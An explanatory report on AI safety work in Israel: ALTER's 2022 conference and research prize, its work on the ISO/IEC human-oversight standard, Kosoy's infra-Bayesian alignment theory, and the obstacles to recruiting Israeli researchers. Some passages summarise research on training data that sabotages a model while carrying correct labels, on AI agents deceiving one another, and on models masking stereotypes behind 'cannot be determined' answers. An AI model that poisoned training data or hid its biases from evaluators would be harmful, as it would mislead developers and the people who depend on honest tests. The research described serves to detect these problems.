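ALTER organised the AI Safety Israel Conference with the Center for Humanities and AI, which the Technion and the University of Haifa run together. The conference took place on 19 and 20 October 2022, with the first day at the Technion and the second at the University of Haifa. David Manheim and Erez Firt, a philosopher who was the centre's academic director, formed the organising committee.

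In its announcement, ALTER wrote that it wanted to build "a community of interest" and then connect interested people with work abroad. It intended the conference mainly for people who would otherwise work on making AI systems more powerful, and not as a place to present new safety research.

The organisers began with problems that many academics already recognised. The website of the AI Safety Israel Conference (2022) first mentioned systems that pursue badly specified objectives, repeat human biases or fail at critical moments, and then said that more powerful systems might cause global catastrophes. The organisers said the conference would explore how current work in various fields could contribute to AI safety.

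The AI Safety Israel Conference's *Program* (2022) followed the same approach:

| Day | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Veronika Bogina and Avital Shulner-Tal, University of Haifa | Teaching people who work with software and AI about fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics |
| | Fazl Barez | An introduction to AI alignment |
| | Sarah Keren, Technion | How collaboration makes groups of AI agents more resilient |
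| | Avi Rosenfeld, Jerusalem College of Technology | Measuring how explainable an AI system is |
| | Yotam Amitai, Technion | Summarising the situations in which two AI agents would act differently |
| 20 October | Tomer Simon, Microsoft Israel | Microsoft's approach to responsible AI |
| | Stuart Armstrong, Aligned AI | Keynote (no title listed) |
| | Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Keynote (no title listed) |
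| | Russell and Yoav Shoham | Public conversation |

Researchers also displayed posters throughout the second day.

Russell was the main attraction, because many Israeli computer scientists who had never heard of ALTER would have known his name. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and 1,500 universities used the textbook, according to the AI Safety Israel Conference's *Meet the Speakers*. Armstrong had worked on AI risk for more than a decade, including on interruptibility, the problem of designing an AI system that people can safely stop. Shoham, a professor emeritus at Stanford, had co-founded AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that builds language models, so he was close to the kind of work ALTER hoped to draw people from.

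Only one talk had alignment in its title. The Israeli academics mostly spoke about fairness, explainability and cooperation between agents, all established research areas. This made AI safety easier to approach because researchers could see a connection to their existing work, but they could also easily conclude that this work was already AI safety and that nothing needed to change. ALTER (2023) later described the conference as highlighting existential and global catastrophic risk, which fits Russell's and Armstrong's talks better than most of the first day.

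### What followed the conference

ALTER judged that the conference had raised the profile of AI safety in Israel and helped ALTER find possible collaborators. Its reports don't include total attendance or the number of attendees who worked on AI capabilities, so it is unclear whether the conference reached its intended audience.

The clearest result was the recruitment of Ram Rachum, whom ALTER met through the conference and made its first funded AI safety fellow. He studied how AI agents cooperate and deceive one another, working with Israeli academics and researchers at DeepMind. He also helped organise a conference in London on when AI systems should disobey. By the end of 2023 he had completed the fellowship, and AAMAS, a major conference on multi-agent systems, had accepted one of his papers. The fellowship had not led directly to a secure job in the field, and ALTER reported that he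 was looking for money to continue.

ALTER had planned a larger follow-up, but the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt within a month of the conference. FTX's charitable fund had given ALTER a grant to cover most of its operations. ALTER continued with cheaper activities. It helped start an Israeli round of the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals and planned a second round. It also held a private question-and-answer session with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who did much to start the field of AI alignment. Twenty people attended, all working on AI safety in Israel or interested in doing so.

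The weekly coworking sessions with EA Israel and an associated reading group went well until the war began in October 2023, and by December both were on hold. A year later there was talk of restarting the coworking days, but ALTER's work with individual researchers remained slow because of the war and a lack of money to support them. ALTER also intended to hold more conferences and was still applying for money for them in May 2024, but none of its half-yearly reports up to mid-2026 describes a second conference.

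Besides limited funding, ALTER found it hard to judge whether a proposed machine-learning project would improve safety more than capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it may also make the model more useful and so speed up its adoption. Manheim screened proposals himself but had limited ability to spot less obvious risks. ALTER therefore asked safety researchers elsewhere for informal advice and matched fellows with mentors who could supervise them better, which limited how many projects it could support. The difficulty is especially relevant to ALTER's original audience, because capabilities researchers are likely to propose projects close to their existing work.

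### A prize for research done in Israel

ALTER resumed its outreach to universities in the second half of 2025 with an annual AI Safety Research Prize, in partnership with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence (IAAI), which already gave an annual award for the best doctoral thesis in AI. The first deadline was 31 December 2025. ALTER named Reuth Mirsky, Sarah Keren and Scott Aaronson as advisers to carry out the final review. Keren had spoken at the 2022 conference, and Aaronson is an American theoretical computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI.

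The prize amount does not appear in ALTER's announcement or on the IAAI's prize page. In an earlier competition, which closed in 2023, ALTER offered $50,000 for a contribution to Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research programme. The new prize is open to a much wider range of work.

Yonatan Slutzky, Yotam Alexander, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen won the first round with a paper on structured state space models, a type of neural network that some developers use instead of the transformers behind most language models. A network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and training tends to find one that also works on new data. The researchers proved that certain training examples can make the network fit its training data but fail on new data. An attacker could use these examples to sabotage a model, and a developer checking the data for wrong labels would not find them because their labels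 are correct.

The two honourable mentions went to a framework that assesses language models' awareness of information security and to "Silenced Biases", by a team that included Rom Himelstein and Amit LeVi, graduate students at the Technion. According to the Technion computer science faculty's *Congratulations to Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi* (2026), tests for bias often use multiple-choice questions, such as whether a person in a certain profession is a man or a woman, with "cannot be determined" as one of the options. A model that always picks this option looks fair. When the researchers prompted models to answer instead of refusing, they found substantial stereotypes. They then built a benchmark of thousands of questions to measure the gap between the preferences a model normally shows and those it has learned.

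All three papers are about reliability, security or bias in current systems. None is obviously about AI systems escaping human control, although hidden flaws in training and misleading tests would matter for that problem too. The prize defines safety broadly enough that it can attract entries from ordinary machine-learning and security laboratories. This breadth makes the entries weaker evidence that those laboratories share ALTER's concern about catastrophes.

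The first round is unlikely to have caused the research it rewarded, since entrants had only a few months between the announcement and the deadline. Israeli academics were already doing related work. For example, the IAAI's 2024 thesis award went to Shauli Ravfogel of Bar-Ilan University for research on interpreting and controlling language models. But a prize can influence what researchers do next and how they describe it. The Technion presented the honourable mention as an "Israeli National AI Safety Research Award", although the prize came from a small nonprofit and a scholarly association. A doctoral student may find it easier to choose a subject that a university celebrates. The deadline for the second round is 30 December 2026.

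### From universities to international committees

While its Israeli programmes struggled, ALTER did more international work. In May 2024 Manheim reported that ALTER had joined the AI Safety Consortium of NIST, the American government's standards agency. It had also taken on a standards fellow, Asher Brass of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and co-hosted a private event on how organisations can contribute to safety standards. By the end of that year, policy and standards had become its main focus. Manheim was also helping to draft the European Union's code of practice for AI models, where he argued for external auditors and evaluators.

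This change had several causes. The war slowed ALTER's work in Israel, and ALTER could not afford to fund promising researchers. Its staff attended meetings of the Israeli parliament's science and technology committee, but ALTER concluded that Israeli regulation was unlikely to have much direct effect. Its new grants in 2025 were only for AI policy.

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but they can influence how people interpret the law. A statute or contract may require a company to follow "best practice" without defining it, and a court or regulator can then compare the company's conduct with a published standard. ALTER expected this to matter for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems but leaves much of the detail to standards. A small organisation can also help write a standard, which it has little hope of doing with a law.

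### The standard on human oversight

ALTER's longest-running example is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). ISO and IEC are international bodies whose members are national standards organisations. The document gives guidance to every type of organisation on how people should control and monitor AI systems.

It extends an earlier specification from ISO/IEC (2024) on whether people can control an automated AI system at all. The specification covers how well an operator can observe the system's state, how control passes from the machine to a person, and what resources that transfer takes. It also covers uncertainty during the transfer and ways to test the arrangements. For example, if a self-driving car on a motorway suddenly hands control back, the driver has to understand the situation and react in time, and something must keep the car safe until then.

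ALTER wanted the new standard to rule out oversight that exists only on paper. For example, a bank might assign an employee to approve automated loan decisions. If hundreds arrive every hour and the employee can't see the reasons for them, the bank has a human "in the loop" but very little oversight. ALTER argued that an organisation should have to show that control or oversight is meaningfully present. It also argued that one or both may be impossible for some systems, which would mean that a company can't always fix an unsuitable system by adding a person.

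Manheim developed the argument in a 2025 paper with a co-author at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They used "control" for action before or during an operation to prevent a failure. "Oversight" mainly meant setting rules, or finding and correcting failures afterwards. For example, if a trading system acts in milliseconds, a supervisor can review its trades at the end of the day and change its limits, but cannot step in before each trade. A standard that treats the two as the same might let a company claim control when it has only oversight.

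ISO standards go through a series of drafts and votes. As ISO's *International Standards in process* (2025) explains, a technical committee first has to reach consensus on a committee draft. The text then becomes a Draft International Standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. A final draft may then go to a confirmation vote with the same threshold. DIN, Germany's national standards body, gives the date on which the oversight project began, and ISO/IEC and ALTER have reported most of the later steps:

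| Stage | Progress of ISO/IEC 42105 |
|---|---|
| Start of the project | 21 August 2023 |
| Committee draft | Ballot opened on 20 December 2024 |
| Draft International Standard | Reached this stage on 24 November 2025; ballot ran until February 2026 |
| Final draft | Reached this stage by mid-2026 |
| Publication | Target date of late 2026 |

ALTER first reported working on the standard at the end of 2024, more than a year after the project began, so it helped to revise an existing plan. During the 2025–26 ballot it was still seeking small wording changes to clarify the oversight requirements. It had explained that technical changes to the text might require a vote on a final draft. The move to that stage suggests the text did change, but ALTER has not reported whether the changes included its own proposals.

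The standard's legal importance is also less certain than ALTER suggested in 2025. European committees have since drafted a separate standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as containing requirements as well as guidance, and as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Companies that need to comply with EU law will probably look to the European standard first. The ISO text could still influence that standard indirectly, since experts often borrow definitions from existing standards.

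ALTER also contributes to other ISO documents. It wants a document on the risks of generative AI to mention loss of control and bioterrorism explicitly, and one on reliability to be clear about the limits of testing. Manheim has also spent much of his time on Evals-Consensus.AI, an alliance trying to establish where experts on AI testing agree. The alliance used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers.

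### Does this work build a community in Israel?

Most of ALTER's policy and standards work does not directly reach Israeli academics. At the end of 2024, ALTER described its policy work as "almost exclusively international" and only its talent development as mainly domestic. The organisations it names as partners in standards work are largely abroad. Much of what happens in the NIST consortium is legally restricted to members, so ALTER can't use it as teaching material. ALTER's reports don't describe a way for Israeli students or academics to join its committee work.

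The work could still be a good use of ALTER's time. If a clearer definition of oversight changes how companies in many countries run their systems, it may do more good than another conference in Haifa. But that would be a success for international policy, and it might not increase the number of Israelis working on AI safety.

ALTER's remaining work with Israeli academics is modest. It includes the prize, some mentoring, and a talk on philosophy and AI that Manheim gave at the Technion in June 2026, which ALTER says was warmly received. Manheim has also written a paper for *Philosophy and Technology*, partly to persuade philosophers that alignment is a serious subject and may be an unsolvable problem. These activities can introduce people to the field, but unlike Rachum's fellowship, they don't pay anyone to work in it.

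Other Israeli academics have come to AI safety through ordinary research funding. Yisroel Mirsky, a security researcher at Ben-Gurion University (not the prize adviser with the same surname), has a European grant to study the risks of AI with human-level abilities across many fields. Before the grant, he already ran a laboratory on offensive uses of AI and had published at leading security conferences. Such a grant can pay for a research team for several years, which ALTER has not been able to offer Israeli academics.

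## How did an alignment theory group grow out of this community?

CoRAL grew only partly out of the Israeli community, because Vanessa Kosoy was already working on alignment before EA Israel existed. She had spent more than 15 years in software engineering and took up alignment research in about 2016. When she appeared on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, she was working on alignment full-time as a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

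The joint talk held by EA Israel and LessWrong Israel gave Kosoy a local audience, and ALTER's launch later gave her an organisation to recruit through. She advertised for a mathematician in April 2022, and in September announced a prize and a "fast track to alignment research" at ALTER. An American donation site also lists the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, which has the same initials and supports researchers in her field.

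### Why build a theory of agents?

The agents in CoRAL's theory build a model of the world and use it to plan towards their goals. Kosoy first described her research programme in 2018 and updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

Kosoy takes cryptography as her model for proving that an alignment method works. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, and others can then focus on checking those assumptions. She accepts that such a proof can fail in practice, just as a secure protocol can't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

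She also thinks experiments alone aren't enough. A safety method may work on every model researchers have tested and then fail on a larger one, or on one with a different design. Without a theory, it is hard to know which other models the results apply to.

The programme is "learning-theoretic" because no designer can tell an agent everything in advance, so the agent has to learn about the world and what its user wants from experience. Researchers measure how well it learns by its regret, the gap between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. Suppose one slot machine pays $6 a round on average and another pays $5. An agent that tries each machine 50 times before settling on the better one has a regret of about $50, which then stops growing. In general, a good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards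 zero.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and a probability for each, called its prior. As evidence comes in, the agent shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it best. If the true hypothesis had a nonzero probability in the prior, the agent's predictions will eventually match what it observes as long as it keeps to the same policy.

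*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) uses a coin to show what can happen when the truth is not among the hypotheses an agent considers. The agent assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and that each flip is independent. In fact the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. At the end of a long run of heads, the agent puts the chance of another head at about two thirds, but an even longer run of tails comes next.

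If the agent always bets on the side it considers more likely, it will lose roughly the first third of every run. Someone who knew the pattern would never lose, so the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of flips. More data doesn't help, because none of the agent's hypotheses allows for runs.

A designer who knew about the runs could add the missing hypothesis, but the real world is too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe it exactly. The world also contains the agent itself, along with people and other AI systems that may be trying to predict its actions. If Alice and Bob each try to simulate the other in full, neither simulation ever finishes.

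One reader of the post objected that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to simulate it. For example, an agent might have to work out whether the numbers labelling a set of networks give the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, or of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general. But if the agent asks about a network in which every point is connected to every other, the two answers are obvious and different, so the label shows which function is being used. The reply was that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that nobody could write down a learnable set of hypotheses that included an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how much harm an inexact description does in a given case.

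### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, lets a single hypothesis contain a set of probability distributions. An agent can then represent what it knows about part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains the difference with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and other people's bets, chooses which question to ask. The other player can bet yes, bet no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1.

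Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no effect on the answer. He expects to gain five cents a round, so he bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time Omega can ask him one he will get wrong. He therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. She agrees with Bob about the questions but does not settle on one view of how Omega chooses between them. Instead, she considers a set of probability distributions, including some in which Omega picks the question she would get wrong. She calculates each option's expected payoff under the least favourable distribution in the set and chooses the option with the highest result. That result is always below zero for betting and exactly zero for declining, so Ingrid declines.

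An infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior over many hypotheses and learns which fit the evidence. It assumes the worst only about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, so Ingrid doesn't have to expect disaster everywhere. If she learns that a stroke in the next few seconds is very unlikely, for instance, she can plan accordingly.

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't remove every obstacle to learning. Kosoy gives another example, a choice between A and B. In one possible world, A leads permanently to a high reward and B permanently to a low one, and in another the rewards are reversed. An agent that chooses wrongly can't go back, so no learning method can guarantee low regret in both worlds. Such traps are common in real life, and CoRAL hopes to deal with them through a separate line of work on agents that reason about their own thinking.

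### What the group has proved

Much of CoRAL's published work is about how quickly an infra-Bayesian agent can learn. In her master's thesis, Kosoy studied a more general version of the slot-machine problem, in which each hypothesis only partly determines what a machine will do and an adversary controls the rest. She showed that for a large class of these problems, regret need grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. At that rate, playing four times as many rounds would double the total regret and halve the average regret per round. Regret here is measured against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, which is less than an agent could earn if it knew the adversary's choices.

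That result didn't provide a way to compute the agent's choices in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case where this is possible. Their simplest learner plays one option many times in a row and averages the outcomes to reduce the noise. It keeps an estimate of the outcomes that each option can produce, and widens the estimate only if an average falls outside it. It then picks the option with the best guaranteed reward under that estimate. Since the estimate starts out too narrow, the learner overestimates the guaranteed rewards at first, and worse-than-expected results correct this. A more refined version achieves the square-root rate, apart from some smaller factors.

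Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method solves all cases. They describe their work as "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment may need.

Specialists in learning theory have accepted some of this research for publication. According to a database of Kosoy's publications, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published her work on these problems in 2025. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which extends the theory to a wider range of decisions, appeared the same year at the Conference on Learning Theory, the field's main annual meeting. Reviewers there can judge whether the mathematics is correct and interesting, but their acceptance doesn't show that it will help to align an AI.

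Kosoy's proposal for an aligned AI, Physicalist Superimitation, is much less developed. The AI would identify its user as an agent within the physical world, work out what the user values and act on it. In 2023 Kosoy described it as an informal model that was not yet fully rigorous. Under its mathematical framework, the AI also couldn't represent a wish that some computation should not happen, so it would ignore a user's objection to simulating a person in pain. Kosoy later called this by far the biggest issue with the framework and proposed a solution.

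### How people join

Kosoy has tried several ways to find collaborators, since few people know both the mathematics and the reasons for doing it. ALTER's $50,000 prize was one, and she wrote *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* partly to help people who wanted to compete for it. She also published the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) for self-study, and she uses it with the people she mentors.

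Many of those people have come through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced researchers for a few months. Kosoy advertised a track there in October 2023. One of her scholars, Hanna Gabor, wrote about how several infra-Bayesian agents might reach agreements, and Kosoy came to consider this the most promising approach to that part of the theory. Another, Ali Cataltepe, found a way to account for computation time. In January 2026 Kosoy was recruiting through PIBBSS, another international research fellowship.

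The difficulty of the material has itself been an obstacle. Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend their own *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* to beginners, partly because its notation is obsolete. A March 2022 advertisement was for someone to help explain the theory. MIRI commissioned the introduction that contains Bob and Ingrid, and its author finished it at CoRAL.

In an undated application, Kosoy asked for funding to add a third researcher to the permanent team for about a year, but the application raised nothing. The 2026 paper later listed Vinayak Pathak as an author with CoRAL as his only affiliation, so the group seems to have found a third researcher anyway.

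### Is the theory too far from real AI?

The main objection is that developers are building powerful AI now, with methods that this theory doesn't yet describe. Kosoy's own plan moves from informal models to toy models and then to "semi-realistic" ones, which people might be able to build if they had a hundred years and all other AI development stopped. The real system would come only after further work.

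The first working infra-Bayesian learning agent appeared in 2026, about six years after the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small problems where the agent's surroundings have no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. It also did well on Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take one box or two. The second box holds a thousand dollars, and the first holds a million only if an accurate predictor expected the agent to leave the second. The agent took only the first box, which is the choice that earns most. These tests are a useful check that the definitions can be turned into a program, but the program is nothing like a language model.

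In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the theory would lead to a solution, but she didn't claim it would be ready in time. She thought it much harder to say when a solution would come, and wrote that most of the work was still ahead. Her answer was to recruit, because the programme has many open problems that people can work on in parallel. She also argued that a theory can help before anyone uses it for calculations, just as understanding heat and entropy helps an engineer think more clearly about engines without working out any numbers. CoRAL's research on how learners exploit patterns built from simpler parts may also help explain why today's neural networks work as well as they do.

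LessWrong reviewers disagreed about the value of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. One considered this kind of work overrated compared with plans to have AI systems do alignment research. Another asked what those systems were supposed to work on, and suggested the problems Kosoy had set out. Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's spouse, thought the theory was more likely to give other researchers warnings and partial tools than to produce a provably aligned AI.

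Kosoy has said that a shortage of competent researchers holds back her research programme, and AI systems that can prove theorems could ease that shortage. They would help less with deciding whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI.

### How Israeli is CoRAL?

CoRAL's strongest connection to Israel is probably academic. Kosoy belongs to the group of Shay Moran, a learning theorist at the Technion, and Israel has long been strong in learning theory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* refers readers to a standard textbook co-written by Shai Shalev-Shwartz of the Hebrew University, and the reading list includes work by Yishay Mansour of Tel Aviv University. A researcher in Israel can therefore work on alignment theory as part of an ordinary doctorate, among people who understand the techniques even if they have no interest in AI risk.

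The link with the country's effective altruists is weaker. ALTER has provided employment and administration, but CoRAL lists a Delaware address, and MATS and PIBBSS recruit internationally. None of the 15 people who built the first infra-Bayesian agent listed an Israeli institution. An Israeli mathematician who wanted to work with Kosoy would mostly have to compete with applicants from around the world for a few places.

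## Why is it hard to recruit Israeli technical talent into alignment?

Israel trains many mathematicians, programmers and security researchers, but few have moved into alignment, and Kosoy's difficulty in finding collaborators is part of this wider problem. According to EA Israel's *A Different Approach to Community Building*, the AI safety channel on the group's Slack had 27 active members in 2023 and was the fastest-growing channel.

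Organisers have attributed the difficulty to military service, demanding jobs, a shortage of local alignment positions, a national preference for practical work and, since October 2023, war. The evidence is mostly organisers' impressions, plus a few people's accounts of their own careers. Nobody seems to have surveyed people who considered alignment and chose something else.

### A well-qualified sceptic

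Shay Ben Moshe was about as promising a candidate as the Israeli groups could have hoped for. At 26 he had two degrees in mathematics and about ten years' experience in programming and cybersecurity, and he had been involved in effective altruism for four years. In 2020 he left a doctorate in mathematics to look for work that would do more good. For several months he spent two or three days a week on the search and talked to more than 25 people, including Arad, whom he met for two hours every week.

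Ben Moshe thought his background made him a very good fit for technical AI safety. He already knew the main arguments for working on it and read some more, but still wasn't convinced. He had hoped to attend one of MIRI's workshops on AI risk, but the pandemic stopped them. He chose a doctorate in computational healthcare over a job on Nevo's flood forecasting team at Google.

In 2022, after failing to find an idea for a new organisation that excited him, he looked at AI safety again. According to EA Israel's review of that year, he was considering moving into the field full-time. By 2023 he was about to start working on alignment with support from the wider movement.

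It took about three years, and at first the argument did not persuade him, so a higher stipend would not have changed his mind in 2020. EA Israel's contribution seems to have been mostly social. His peers were joining cybersecurity start-ups, and he doubted he would have tried healthcare without friends who admired the choice instead of thinking it crazy.

Most Israeli engineers have probably never considered the argument that AI poses an existential risk. Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister, has spoken publicly about the risk. Under a forum post by Yonatan, *Former Israeli prime minister speaks about AI x-risk*, a commenter wondered why Bennett had done nothing about it in office, and described the subject as "out of mind entirely for Israelis". That is one person's impression, but it fits EA Israel's experience of having to explain its ideas from the beginning to almost everyone.

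Others know the movement well and dislike it. Guy Raveh, who helped write EA Israel's 2021 survey report, has a master's degree in applied mathematics and the theory of machine learning, which is close to what alignment theory requires. He is now doing a doctorate in the mathematics of climate at the University of Reading. His forum profile says he gave up on the movement because of its racism, "Rationality and weirdness". He also objects to the way effective altruists use Bayesian reasoning when too little evidence will arrive in time to correct a bad first guess. Many estimates of AI risk would be open to that objection.

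### Does military service get in the way?

In 2020 Manheim said the difficulty of running student groups was partly due to military service, which leaves students older and more focused on their careers. Students were still EA Israel's most important audience, so it tried to reach them through fellowships and an academic course instead.

Military service before university may make Israeli students more career-minded and less likely to join clubs, but this explanation has limits. Noam Shwartz organised three events at Tel Aviv University within a few months as her fellowship project, and EA Israel counted more than 100 participants. Being career-minded may even help, since students choosing a job have a reason to listen to career advice. Singapore also conscripts most young men before university, and it has a group listed in the AISafety.com directory.

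Military service probably matters more because of what it trains people to do. In Globes' *AI experts command the highest salaries in Israeli tech* (July 2025), Aviv Yonas of the venture group Team8 says that most professional training in cybersecurity begins in the army, while AI has no equivalent. Yonas describes an AI workforce split between academics with no industry experience and engineers with no research background. Alignment research often requires both kinds of experience.

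Ben Moshe's service shows that the effects can be mixed. He joined at 18 and served for five years, mostly as a cybersecurity researcher and finally as a team leader, while completing a degree in mathematics. He left with useful contacts and marketable skills, which gave him an attractive alternative to charitable work but also enough savings and security to take risks with his career.

One way round the problem is to reach people before they enlist. Yuval Shapira, EA Israel's first community manager, started a small lecturing business in 2022 whose clients included start-ups and *mechinot*, programmes that prepare young people for the army. However, someone who hears a talk at 18 might not choose a career until 25, and there are no figures on how many listeners later got involved.

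### What a career change costs

By 2023 the volunteers who had founded EA Israel were too busy to stay as involved as before, and the group depended on paid organisers. The staff concluded from EA Israel's 2021 survey that many followers wanted to do more but did not yet have the time. Some had asked how to take part with less "totality", presumably meaning without reorganising their lives around it. Only 73 of at least 1,300 followers answered the general survey, and the busiest probably ignored it.

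Someone who wants to do alignment research full-time also has to consider money. Average pay in technology is more than twice the national average, according to official figures in Globes' *Average wage rises, tech wages jump* (2026). The table's salary for generative AI developers comes from GotFriends, an Israeli recruitment company, and is a year older than the official figures. MATS (2026), the research fellowship through which Kosoy has found several collaborators, publishes its stipends in dollars, which the table converts at three shekels to the dollar.

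| | Monthly pay in shekels |
|---|---|
| Developer of generative AI, first half of 2025 | 46,755 |
| Average employee in technology, May 2026 | 35,760 |
| MATS fellow during an extension ($7,680) | about 23,000 |
| Average employee in Israel, June 2026 | 15,223 |
| MATS fellow during the first ten weeks ($5,000) | about 15,000, plus housing, meals and travel |

An average technology employee who joined MATS would take a pay cut of more than half for ten weeks. Free housing in California offsets some of this, but less for someone still paying rent in Tel Aviv. More than 80% of fellows then continue for another six to twelve months on a higher stipend, which is about two-thirds of average technology pay and half of what a generative AI developer was earning a year earlier.

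A local nonprofit is unlikely to pay better. Even if EA Israel spent its whole annual budget of about $220,000 on its 2.3 full-time posts, each would cost about 24,000 shekels a month, including employer taxes and contributions.

The gap in pay can be temporary, though. MATS reports that 80% of the people who finished its programme before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, has hired more than 35% of past participants in its four-month research fellowship to work on safety full-time. Large AI companies pay very well, so an engineer who expects to get such a job might accept a year on a stipend. It is harder to recruit someone with a family and a mortgage who doesn't know whether a job will follow.

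High wages can also fund a career change. Ben Moshe's healthcare doctorate had no salary or scholarship, so he agreed to work on it about three days a week and supported himself with part-time security work. He pointed out that working fewer hours reduces take-home pay less than it seems, because Israel taxes the top part of a high salary most heavily, and that freelancers can sometimes earn more per hour than employees. An engineer could use the same arrangement to study alignment.

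The job market is not equally good for all technology workers. Technology wages rose 13.7% in the year to May 2026, but the number of jobs stayed at about 397,000. Globes suggests that AI may be raising productivity while making some programming work redundant. Programmers whose prospects are getting worse might be more willing to retrain for alignment work, although no Israeli group has reported this so far.

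Engineers in California or London face a similar pay cut when they leave a large company for a safety fellowship. Israel may differ in how much of its technical talent works in an industry that can outbid nonprofits.

### Where would they work?

A person who is persuaded by the argument and willing to take a pay cut still needs a job, and may not want to emigrate for it. Ben Moshe was willing to travel and to work remotely, but not to leave Israel for long. He applied to be a software engineer at Vow, an Australian company that grows meat from cells. After a short interview, he and the head of engineering concluded that the job would be hard to do from another country.

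An economics student who hoped to work on AI policy, but whose girlfriend wanted to stay in Israel, asked the international forum about the same problem. Arad replied that the Hebrew University and Tel Aviv University were good places to train, but he gave only about a 25% chance that Israel would have senior academics working on AI governance or global priorities within five years.

Technical research has better prospects. In December 2025 the Technion advertised a job talk (a lecture by a candidate for an academic post) called *Fundamentals of Aligning General-Purpose AI*, about basic flaws in the methods developers use to align models with human preferences. This suggests that a researcher can now present alignment to an Israeli computer science or data science faculty as a main field of work, though it doesn't show that the Technion hired the speaker.

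Researchers who want to study how the largest models are trained have few Israeli employers to choose from. When Globes looked for Israeli teams that build language models from scratch, it could name only AI21 Labs, Nvidia's software division and the new local office of Safe Superintelligence, the company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Most other Israeli AI engineers adapt existing models or connect them to products. Computing power is also limited. Lior Rokach, a computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University who sits on a United Nations panel on AI, told the news agency JNS that Israel has exceptional people but is too small to compete for "massive computer resources" (*Important for Israeli to be on United Nations panel on artificial intelligence*).

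Some members have thought about creating employers. Ido Gedanken, who joined the venture fund Jimpact, led a 2022 study of whether the fund could invest in AI safety start-ups. EA Israel reported no investments afterward. Start-ups would suit Israel because it has many experienced founders, but start-ups need customers, and much alignment research has none.

Amit LeVi, whose work on hidden bias earned an honourable mention in ALTER's prize competition, got into alignment without leaving Israel for long. In the announcement of his master's seminar, *What I've learned so far about the illusion of safety in LLM alignment* (2025), he dates his start to 2023, when he was a Technion undergraduate on exchange at EPFL in Switzerland. In graduate courses there, he first trained language models and adjusted them to behave safely. By early 2024 he was back in Haifa, doing alignment research with the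 Technion professor Avi Mendelson.

LeVi had to go abroad to discover the subject, but he could pursue it in Israel. He mentions courses and a supervisor, but no community group. His experience also suggests a low-effort way to recruit. A lecturer who adds a few weeks on safety to an ordinary AI course may reach students who would never come to an EA meeting.

Even a specialist with very relevant training may have to start in AI safety alone. Aharon Azulay wrote a doctorate at the Hebrew University on the interpretability and robustness of neural networks, then spent four years at Lightricks, an Israeli maker of photo and video software, where he developed image-generating models that people have used millions of times. He has focused on technical AI safety since October 2024, and his online CV lists this work as self-directed research, with no employer.

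Few countries have many alignment jobs. MATS runs mainly in Berkeley and London and accepts remote participants only in exceptional cases, so a programmer in Madrid or Warsaw would usually have to move to take part, as would one in Haifa. In an international survey of effective altruists, a lack of jobs was among the four most common barriers to getting more involved. Moving may be harder for Israelis only because they have fewer alternatives within a short train ride or flight of home.

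### Practical people and a failed climate team

EA Israel's organisers believed that Israelis prefer action to talk. If they were right, alignment theory should be especially hard to promote, because a mathematician may work for years on a theorem whose use is uncertain. Interpretability and security should be easier to promote, since a weekend hackathon can produce something that works.

The survey only partly supports the organisers' view. Half of the respondents wanted to hear about opportunities to volunteer, but two-thirds wanted lectures on particular subjects. The pandemic had kept the group from holding events in person for most of a year, which may have made lectures more attractive than usual. It is also not clear that the preference for action is specific to Israelis. An organiser of EA Netherlands read the group's strategy in 2020 and replied that Dutch members were very similar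 and also wanted to do things once they had joined a community.

Many Israelis prefer to help fellow citizens, which may make it hard to raise money for malaria prevention in Africa but is less of an obstacle to work on AI safety. A global catastrophe would threaten Israelis too, so someone who cares mainly about Israel could still decide to work on alignment. But they may think Israel has more urgent dangers.

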